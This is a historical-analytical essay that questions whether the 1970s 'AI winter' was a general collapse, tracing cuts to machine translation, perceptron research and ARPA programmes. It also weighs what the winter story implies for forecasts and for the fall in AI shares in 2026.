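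The machine translation and AI groups overlapped. The Air Force and the Navy had supported Newell and Simon's work as well as machine translation. Licklider, then at IBM, told ALPAC that he would not advise the company to set up a machine translation service. Victor Yngve ran MIT's translation project in the same electronics laboratory that had given Minsky and McCarthy their first room.

Yngve had also concluded that the two fields faced the same problem. He wrote in 1964 that translation had come up against a "semantic barrier", and that a machine would have to understand a text before it could translate it properly. In the committee's samples, for example, the Air Force's system printed "onion/bow" in a list of plants, because the Russian word *luk* means both. A human translator would know from the context that it meant "onion".

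By 1973 Lighthill was treating machine translation as a part of AI, and the 1984 panel discussed it as a possible precedent for an AI winter. Haigh's Communications of the ACM column cites machine translation as an early example of the danger of relying on very few funders. Some online accounts date the start of the first AI winter to the 1966 report. They therefore count machine translation's losses as AI's, although machine translation mostly had its own sponsors and meetings.

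### Rosenblatt's perceptrons

Neural networks have a better claim than machine translation to be part of AI, though *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) notes that some writers used to treat them as a competitor to AI. The best-known early ones were the perceptrons of Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The Office of Naval Research paid for his work and announced it to the press in July 1958. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

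The reporters had seen a more modest demonstration, in which a simulated perceptron correctly classified 97 of 100 squares as being on the left or the right. It could not have reliably distinguished squares from triangles in different places, because it measured similarity by how much two images overlapped.

A single-layer network like this multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. It cannot compute "exclusive or", which should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on, because if each input passes the threshold alone, both together will pass it too. Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output removes this limit, but in the 1960s nobody had a reliable way to train the extra connections.

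In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of such limits. They proved, for example, that perceptrons whose units each saw only a small part of an image could not tell whether a figure was in one piece. They could not prove much about networks with more layers, but guessed that these would disappoint too. In the usual account, the book stopped neural network research for more than a decade.

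### Did the book cause the decline?

For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved and found that the main American groups were in trouble well before 1969. Their members knew about the limits of their networks. In 1961 one researcher used "exclusive or" as an example of what single-layer networks could not do, and in 1962 Rosenblatt himself published a list of fifteen unsolved problems.

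Bernard Widrow said his group at Stanford "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training networks with several layers. In about 1965 he turned to adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to remove unwanted signals. His group's learning rule worked very well in these filters, and engineers later used it in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines. He considered Minsky and Papert's results irrelevant to his work.

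Charles Rosen's group at SRI gave up its neural network machine, Minos, in 1965 or 1966, when its money was running out and the researchers could not train more than one layer. Of the three groups that Olazaran studied most closely, only Rosenblatt's was still working on neural networks when *Perceptrons* appeared.

Rosenblatt was short of money well before the book came out, according to Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research. Denicoff recalled that his office could usually offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions, and he was certain that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger sums. But a Cornell colleague said at a tribute in 1971, shortly after Rosenblatt died in a boating accident, that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until recently. He blamed the Mansfield Amendment for the loss. Neither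 account is fully reliable, because Denicoff was remembering events some twenty years later and the colleague was speaking at a memorial. If the colleague was right, Rosenblatt lost the money at about the time both the book and the amendment appeared, and it would be hard to say how much the book mattered.

*Perceptrons* therefore came out too late to start the decline, but its arguments had circulated early enough to do so. Minsky had been quarrelling with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, and he also consulted for SRI. Rosen complained that Minsky had "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Papert later admitted that there had been "some hostility in the energy behind the research", partly because he and Minsky thought money was being wasted on neural networks.

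Olazaran calls the book the last push. He stresses that it did not prove that multilayer networks would fail, and he attributes its success largely to the growing power of the researchers on Minsky's side. Their power probably explains why so few people returned to the subject in the 1970s. It is a weaker explanation for why people had left, since Widrow and the SRI researchers all said they had got stuck on the same technical problem.

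It is also hard to say how much work stopped. Minsky and Papert wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, but Minsky told Olazaran that there may have been thousands of projects.

### One branch's loss was another's gain

Most of what is known about SRI suggests that AI as a whole did not shrink when neural network research did. Rosen's group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach it Lisp, and proposed building a robot instead of continuing its work on neural networks. ARPA took up to two years to agree, partly because some of the people Rosen had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew his group had worked on them. ARPA then funded the robot, Shakey, for six or seven years. The researchers had won this funding by leaving neural networks in the 1960s, and they lost it in the 1970s.

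The symbolic approach gained prestige in the same way. Newell thought it had separated from its rivals by about 1965. In 1976 he and Simon cited the lack of any specific competing theory of intelligence as evidence for the symbolic approach. That argument was much easier to make once most of the competition had gone.

### What is left for 1974–1980

The table lists the episodes that people usually assign to the first winter.

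| Date | Country | Branch | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966, after earlier losses | United States | Machine translation | Armed services, National Science Foundation, CIA |
| About 1965–1971 | United States | Neural networks | Office of Naval Research and others |
| 1969 onwards | United States | Any basic research with no clear military use | Defense Department |
| 1973 onwards | Britain | Robotics and other basic AI | Science Research Council |
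| 1973 or later | United States | Robotics, mainly at SRI | ARPA |
| By 1975 | United States | Basic research, such as theorem proving | ARPA |
| 1976 | United States | Speech understanding | ARPA |

If we exclude machine translation, neural networks and Britain, the American winter of 1974–1980 consists of the decisions in the last three rows of the table, all made by a single agency, and the law behind some of them.

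They were not trivial, though. If Hammond's figures for 1973 leave out speech, ARPA and the National Science Foundation were spending about $9 million a year on AI, including the $3 million planned for speech. Ending the speech programme would have removed a third of that, not counting inflation or any loss in robotics. The actual fall may have been smaller, because ARPA may have moved some of the speech money to newer AI projects.

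### Should the cuts count as one winter?

A defender of the standard story could answer that sorting the cuts by date and funder hides what they had in common. In each case researchers demonstrated a program on a small, convenient problem, sponsors or reporters expected much more, and the method failed on harder problems. Pierce complained that miniature models of language had been "seriously deceptive", and Lighthill made a very similar complaint about SHRDLU's table of blocks seven years later. If overpromising kept producing the same result, insisting on the different dates seems pedantic.

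The earlier cuts still left machine translation and neural networks short of money in 1975, so anyone who looked across AI and its neighbouring fields that year would have seen several underfunded subjects at once. Disappointment with one field may have made sponsors more suspicious of the next, although there is little direct evidence that ARPA's officials had machine translation in mind when they tightened their funding terms.

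But overpromising does not predict very well who lost funding. Simon and Newell made some of the boldest promises in 1958, the year of Rosenblatt's press announcement, yet over the next decade their approach gained support as his declined. It may matter just as much that the sponsors had other work to fund. The government could hire human translators, ARPA could fund symbolic programs instead of perceptrons, and Heilmeier could fund sonar and command centres instead of theorem proving.

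Even if overselling caused all of the cuts, they would still belong to different periods. Machine translation and perceptrons are fair examples of what can happen to an oversold technology, but sponsors had withdrawn their money from both by 1971, so those cuts cannot be part of a fall in funding that began in 1974.

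## What the winter story is used to argue today

People arguing about the future of AI still treat the American winter of the 1970s as a general collapse, even if it amounted to a few decisions at ARPA. They cite it to predict another winter, to urge researchers to promise less, and to explain why progress fell short of the early forecasts. It was also an obvious comparison when AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Some of these arguments depend much more than others on the first winter having happened.

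### Has AI had enough winters to predict another?

Many people argue that because AI has had two winters, it will probably have a third. In *A Brief History of AI*, Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022) write that the field has "essentially fallen apart twice in its lifetime" and suggest ways to prevent another collapse. In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) warn that without new policies AI "risks repeating the historical pattern of overshoot and collapse".

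Laplace's rule of succession turns a count like this into a rough probability. If something happened in *s* of the last *n* periods, the rule puts its chance of happening in the next one at (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The added 1 and 2 come from assuming at the start that every underlying rate is equally likely, and they keep a short record from producing a forecast of 0 or 100 percent. The Dartmouth workshop took place seventy years ago, so counting in decades, *n* is 7.

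| Winters counted | Calculation | Chance of a winter in the next decade | 90% range for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3/9 | 33% | 11–60% |
| One | 2/9 | 22% | 5–47% |

Dropping the first winter lowers the chance from 33 to 22 percent, but neither figure is very reliable. Even under the rule's assumptions, the underlying rate could easily be 15 or 45 percent in either case. Dividing winters by decades would give 29 percent for two winters and 14 percent for one. With one winter, the choice of formula changes the estimate almost as much as dropping the first winter does.

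The count is also unclear. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes the later winter as a two-decade slump. If we counted decades spent in winter rather than separate winters, that slump would count as two, and the rule would give 33 percent even if the 1970s were not counted as a winter. The rule also treats all seven decades as alike, although a military agency paid for most American AI research in the 1970s and companies and investors pay for most AI work now.

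The Chinese publication Dongcha Beating studied 914 AI companies in *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), which the news site Huxiu republished. Its analysts recognise only one true winter, in the late 1980s. Attendance at the AAAI's annual conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. The analysts also compared the companies' funding in each branch of AI, such as computer vision or self-driving cars, with the year before. In 14 of 84 comparisons, a branch lost more than half its funding. Yet private investment in AI as a whole has not fallen by more than 22 percent in any year since 2013.

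These were investments in companies, not research grants. Several of the falls also followed the same peak in about 2021, so they were not 14 independent events. But they suggest that people who specialise in one branch run a much greater risk of losing their funding than the field as a whole does. ARPA's decisions in the 1970s followed a similar pattern. Speech and robotics lost money while officials looked for projects on sonar and command centres.

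### A model of boom and bust

Roman and Bertolotti use a mathematical model instead of a count. In its simplest form, a technology has a supply *x*, a demand *y* and an investment *z*, which change at these rates:

*x*′ = *bz* − *dx*

*y*′ = *ry*(1 − *y*/*u*) − *αxy*

*z*′ = *αxy* − *cz*

Investment builds supply, which shrinks if nobody renews it. Demand grows towards the market size, *u*, but sales, given by the term *αxy*, use up that demand. Sales also attract new investment, which also fades.

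The outcome depends on *α*, which sets how readily supply meets demand and how much investment follows. With Roman and Bertolotti's values, supply dies out when *α* is below 0.001, and the market settles down when *α* is between 0.001 and about 0.005. Above that, the market keeps swinging. Good sales attract so much investment that supply overshoots and exhausts demand, and investment then dries up until demand recovers.

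They then link ten technologies, each connected to five others on average, so that growth in one enlarges its neighbours' markets. This makes crashes more likely. In the simple version, the threshold for *α* is inversely proportional to market size, so if a market grew fivefold, the threshold would fall from about 0.005 to 0.001. A level of investment that is stable in a small market can therefore become unstable as the market grows. In the linked model, the booms and busts are irregular, and demand eventually collapses to zero.

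The model shows how a crash could happen without any scientific failure, but it doesn't estimate how likely a crash is. Roman and Bertolotti chose its parameter values to illustrate types of behaviour. They compared the resulting pattern by eye with trading in NFTs (digital certificates of ownership), not with a record of AI funding, and they write that they "do not suggest inevitability". They recommend letting knowledge spread more freely between technologies, but in the linked model faster spread can cause crashes. Their partial answer is to distribute connections evenly instead of running them through a few dominant companies.

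Evidence that the first winter was mild would not count against this model, because Roman and Bertolotti discuss the AI winter of the 1980s. The 1970s would also be a poor test, because the model depends on investors responding to sales, and AI had almost nothing to sell in 1974.

### Sixteen charts of summers and winters

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, collected 16 published charts that show the history of AI as a line rising in "summers" and falling in "winters". They rescaled each chart to run from −10 at its lowest point to +10 at its highest, then combined them into a single curve.

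The stretching removes the size of each decline, which matters most in a dispute about severity. A 5 percent dip and a 90 percent collapse would both appear as −10 if each were the worst winter on its chart.

Combining the charts also helps only if they make different mistakes. Independent errors partly cancel out, but copied errors do not. If every chart is equally unreliable and any two charts' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* charts keeps a fraction √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*) of a single chart's typical error. For 16 charts, this gives:

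| Correlation between the charts' errors | Error left after averaging | Number of independent charts that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 73% | About 2 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 |

Nobody has measured the correlation between these charts, but there is good evidence of copying. Toosi and colleagues adapted their chart from one that Noguchi and others published in 2018. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen list both works among their 16, so they very probably counted the same curve twice. Other chart makers could have taken their dates from Wikipedia or Crevier's book without saying so. If they did, 16 charts with a dip in the 1970s could be little better evidence than one.

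Pitkäranta and Hyvönen give a good reason to distrust the charts. They wanted to show that historians of AI had forgotten the Semantic Web, an attempt to make web pages readable by programs that could reason about them. The charts mostly place 1995 to 2010 in a winter, but research on the Semantic Web boomed after 2000. A chart can be a fair record of AI's reputation and still miss a great deal of research. Haigh makes much the same complaint about histories of the 1970s.

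### Would smaller promises have prevented the cuts?

Some researchers take the winters as a reason to promise less. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, advises people who work on language technology on how to talk to journalists. He thinks the field loses little by keeping expectations realistic, and could lose far more if public interest suddenly collapsed.

Wilson says that Schank and Minsky referred to a winter in the 1970s, although the transcript of the 1984 panel does not support this. But he bases his argument mainly on James Hendler's explanation of the later winter, which has three parts. First, American agencies cut AI funding in the 1970s, and the effects took five to ten years to appear. Second, AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, in favour of subjects where they had made less progress. Third, computers became much cheaper, which upset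 the balance of power in research. For example, ordinary workstations replaced the expensive machines built to run Lisp, and Symbolics, which made such machines, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993.

If the cuts of the 1970s were mild, the first part of Hendler's explanation becomes weaker, but the other two are unaffected.

The American cuts of the 1970s do little to support the advice to promise less, because the Defense Department wanted military uses, and a researcher could keep every promise and still have no military use to offer. More modest promises might have helped a little. Moravec remembered officials who wanted to punish laboratories for exaggerating, and an official who must cut something may well start with whatever has disappointed him. The late 1980s support Wilson's advice better, because companies had bought expert systems and found them disappointing. But Haigh writes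 that budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed to ARPA's retreat in that period.

Promising less may also bring in less funding. Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that AI depended on persuading rich sponsors that "spectacular success was just around the corner". The analysts at Dongcha Beating make the same point about companies. They think an over-optimistic timetable helps raise money, and that much research would never be funded without one.

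Suppose a modest laboratory receives $1 million a year for ten years. A boastful one receives $3 million a year for five years, disappoints its sponsor, and then receives $500,000 a year for another five. The boastful laboratory loses most of its staff, but it receives $17.5 million in all, compared with $10 million for the modest one. If the sponsor loses faith in the whole field and also halves the modest laboratory's grant after five years, that laboratory's total falls to $7.5 million because of promises the other one made.

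Restraint is hard to organise because whoever exaggerates gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the backlash. Wilson admits that one careful researcher is unlikely to change how the public sees the field. He therefore suggests that researchers do something that also helps them individually and talk about successes that people no longer think of as AI or language research, such as spam filters, early search engines and the programs that made old printed texts searchable.

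Toosi and colleagues also blame exaggeration for the first winter, but they wrongly describe the ALPAC and Lighthill reports as mostly about neural networks. Their advice to make careful claims is sound regardless of what happened in the 1970s, because doctors need to know when a method isn't ready to use. They cite a review of more than 400 studies that used machine learning to detect Covid-19 or predict its course from chest images. The reviewers found none of the methods fit for clinical use.

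### Failed forecasts and lost grants

A forecast can fail while its funding continues, but people often tell the failure of the early AI forecasts and the loss of funding as one story. Toosi and colleagues write that the cuts "slowed the advancement of AI". That claim can be used to excuse the early forecasters, on the grounds that they might have been right if their sponsors had been more patient.

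The dates leave little room to blame the failed forecasts on funding cuts. The predictions that Simon and Newell published in 1958 were due by 1968, when ARPA was still funding AI generously. Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1960 had only six years left by 1974. If funding and the number of researchers largely held up after that, cuts don't explain those six years either. So although the revisionist account is more favorable to the field's history than the standard story, it makes the early forecasts look worse.

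The excuse still has some merit, because basic research at ARPA did lose support. It fits the mathematician I. J. Good best, because he attached a price to his forecast. In 1962 he guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Licklider's figure for ARPA's basic research in AI up to 1975, more than $50 million, is at the bottom of that range. But Good had already moved his date to about 1994 by 1970, before the supposed winter began.

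In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser collected forecasts, including Good's, to test the common argument that today's forecasts are probably too optimistic because people overhyped AI in the past. He judged that the hype was worst from 1956 to 1973, and found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after that. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful expert systems.

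Some of the most famous forecasts are also unreliable as quotations. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this, and the reporter made other mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in AI or close to it is better evidence of what people in the field expected. Of these, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50 years. Even before the Science Research Council published Lighthill's report, nearly three-quarters of the respondents were more cautious than Simon had been.

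Muehlhauser also noticed that histories disagree about the winter. Nils Nilsson of SRI, in a 2009 history, called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" for AI. He acknowledged that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report had made basic research difficult, but thought that the promise of applications had "sustained overall funding levels from both government and industry". Danny Hillis, who first visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, remembered it being in a state of "explosive growth". Both men belonged to leading laboratories, which suffered most in the standard story, and Nilsson's had lost its robotics money. Nilsson's testimony is strong, but he gave no figures in the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, so it is weak evidence of actual funding levels.

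Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Muehlhauser, but other studies bear on the same question. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed, and the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. These findings are a good reason to distrust such predictions, whether or not AI funding was cut in the 1970s.

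Forecasters have also been too cautious. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* compares what experts predicted in 2016 with what happened. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Someone who assumed that all AI forecasts were too hopeful would have been wrong about text and code.

The largest recent collection of promises comes from Dongcha Beating, whose analysts found 239 public predictions with a target year. Of the 124 with a clear outcome, 13 came true on time (about 10 percent), 5 came true late, 17 came partly true, and 89 are still unfulfilled. These figures are less general than they look, because 95 of the 239 promises were about self-driving and Elon Musk alone made 78.

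Investment in self-driving recovered even though most of the promises were still unfulfilled. Corrected for inflation, it fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

### The fall in AI shares in 2026

Shares in AI companies fell heavily in November 2026. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) links the first large drop, on 5 November, to worries about financing, delays to data centres, the returns on AI spending and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq share index had entered a correction, usually a fall of at least 10 percent from its peak, after voters backed limits on data centres. On 20 November the index fell another 5.28 percent and lost all its gains for the year,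 according to AFP's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

Before the worst of the falls, the economist Paul Krugman predicted in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* (Krugman 2026) that companies would postpone or cancel many of their announced projects because lenders were losing confidence and the public hated them. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the technology behind today's chatbots, wrote that the falls "sure look like a bubble popping to me". His argument in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus 2026) is mostly about profits and debt. In *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, Croucher (2026) read the same falls as a judgement on how companies pay for AI, and added, "What is bad for AI's investors is not necessarily bad for AI."

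Neither Marcus nor Croucher called this a winter. Dongcha Beating's analysts raised the question in the article that Huxiu republished on 3 December. They answered that since the late 1980s investors have moved from one kind of AI to another but have never all left the field at once.

The situation differs from that of 1974 in almost every way that affects funding.

| | 1974 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
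| Main funders | ARPA, with perhaps three-quarters of the field's support | Large technology companies, their lenders and private investors |
| Users | Mostly researchers, with a few outside laboratories | The general public and companies of all kinds |
| Revenue | Almost none | $115.8 billion in one quarter for the chipmaker Nvidia alone |
| First sign of trouble | An official questions a grant | Share prices fall and borrowing costs rise |

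In 1973 ARPA and the National Science Foundation were spending about $9 million a year on AI, assuming ARPA spent as much on speech research as it had planned. Consumer prices have risen roughly sevenfold since then, which makes that about $65 million in today's money. Private investment in AI was $344.7 billion in 2025, more than 5,000 times as much. The comparison is loose, because the 1973 money paid for research and the 2025 money bought shares in companies. But no single official could now withdraw most of the funding.

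Nvidia's revenue, which had more than doubled in a year, is weaker evidence of demand than it seems, because its customers buy chips with money raised from investors. Croucher notes that Nvidia has invested in some of those customers and backed loans for their data centres. The European Central Bank also found that free cash flow had turned negative that year for most of the big American cloud companies, meaning they were spending more on running costs and investment than they took in.

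Share prices, research funding and what AI can do can change separately. A crash does not make a program work less well, and share prices can fall because interest rates rise, even if no company dismisses a researcher. The three are connected, but with delays. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the data-centre capacity that the United States was expected to add in 2028. If that happened, companies would have less computing power for research than they had planned, and progress might slow. The falls in share prices in November 2026 are therefore strong evidence about investors' confidence, weak evidence about future research funding, and almost no evidence about what AI systems can do.

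A mild first winter changes little here, because 1974 is a poor comparison. ARPA's AI programme was funded by the government and had no shareholders. The late 1980s are closer, since companies were selling AI products and running out of customers. Croucher uses the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s as a precedent. Many of the companies that built the networks went bankrupt, but demand eventually caught up and others used the networks.

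AI today resembles AI in the 1970s in one respect, its dependence on a few sources of money. According to Dongcha Beating, AI received 82.7 percent of American venture capital in 2026, and the capital spending of four large technology companies reached 2.44 percent of US GDP. If those four companies cut their spending at the same time, the effect on some laboratories could be as sudden as that of Heilmeier's arrival in 1975.

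### A useful warning with the wrong dates

The best defence of the winter story is that people who have heard it are more likely to prepare for a fall in funding, whether or not its history of ARPA is accurate. Drew McDermott's 1984 warning is the best example. He thought the collapse he described was unlikely, but by the end of the decade, in Haigh's words, it was taking place "just as described", and anyone who had prepared for it would have been better off.

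The probabilities support this defence. If a precaution costs a laboratory $1 and saves it $5 if a winter comes within ten years, Laplace's rule gives an expected saving of $1.67 based on two past winters and $1.11 based on one, so the precaution is worth taking either way. The dispute about the 1970s would change the decision only for precautions that would save between 3 and 4.5 times their cost if a winter came.

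The story is less useful for deciding which precautions to take, especially when it is exaggerated. In July 2026 an Indian news site published *This book reveals how an AI winter, caused by poor machine translation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an extract from a popular history of AI. Its headline says the winter "nearly killed the technology". But American sponsors stopped funding most machine translation in 1966, while ARPA was still funding AI generously. A reader who believed the headline would conclude that one bad product can destroy a whole field, and might focus only on making modest promises.

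The 1970s are better evidence for a different precaution, having several sponsors. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had several, and he could barely remember a funding cut.
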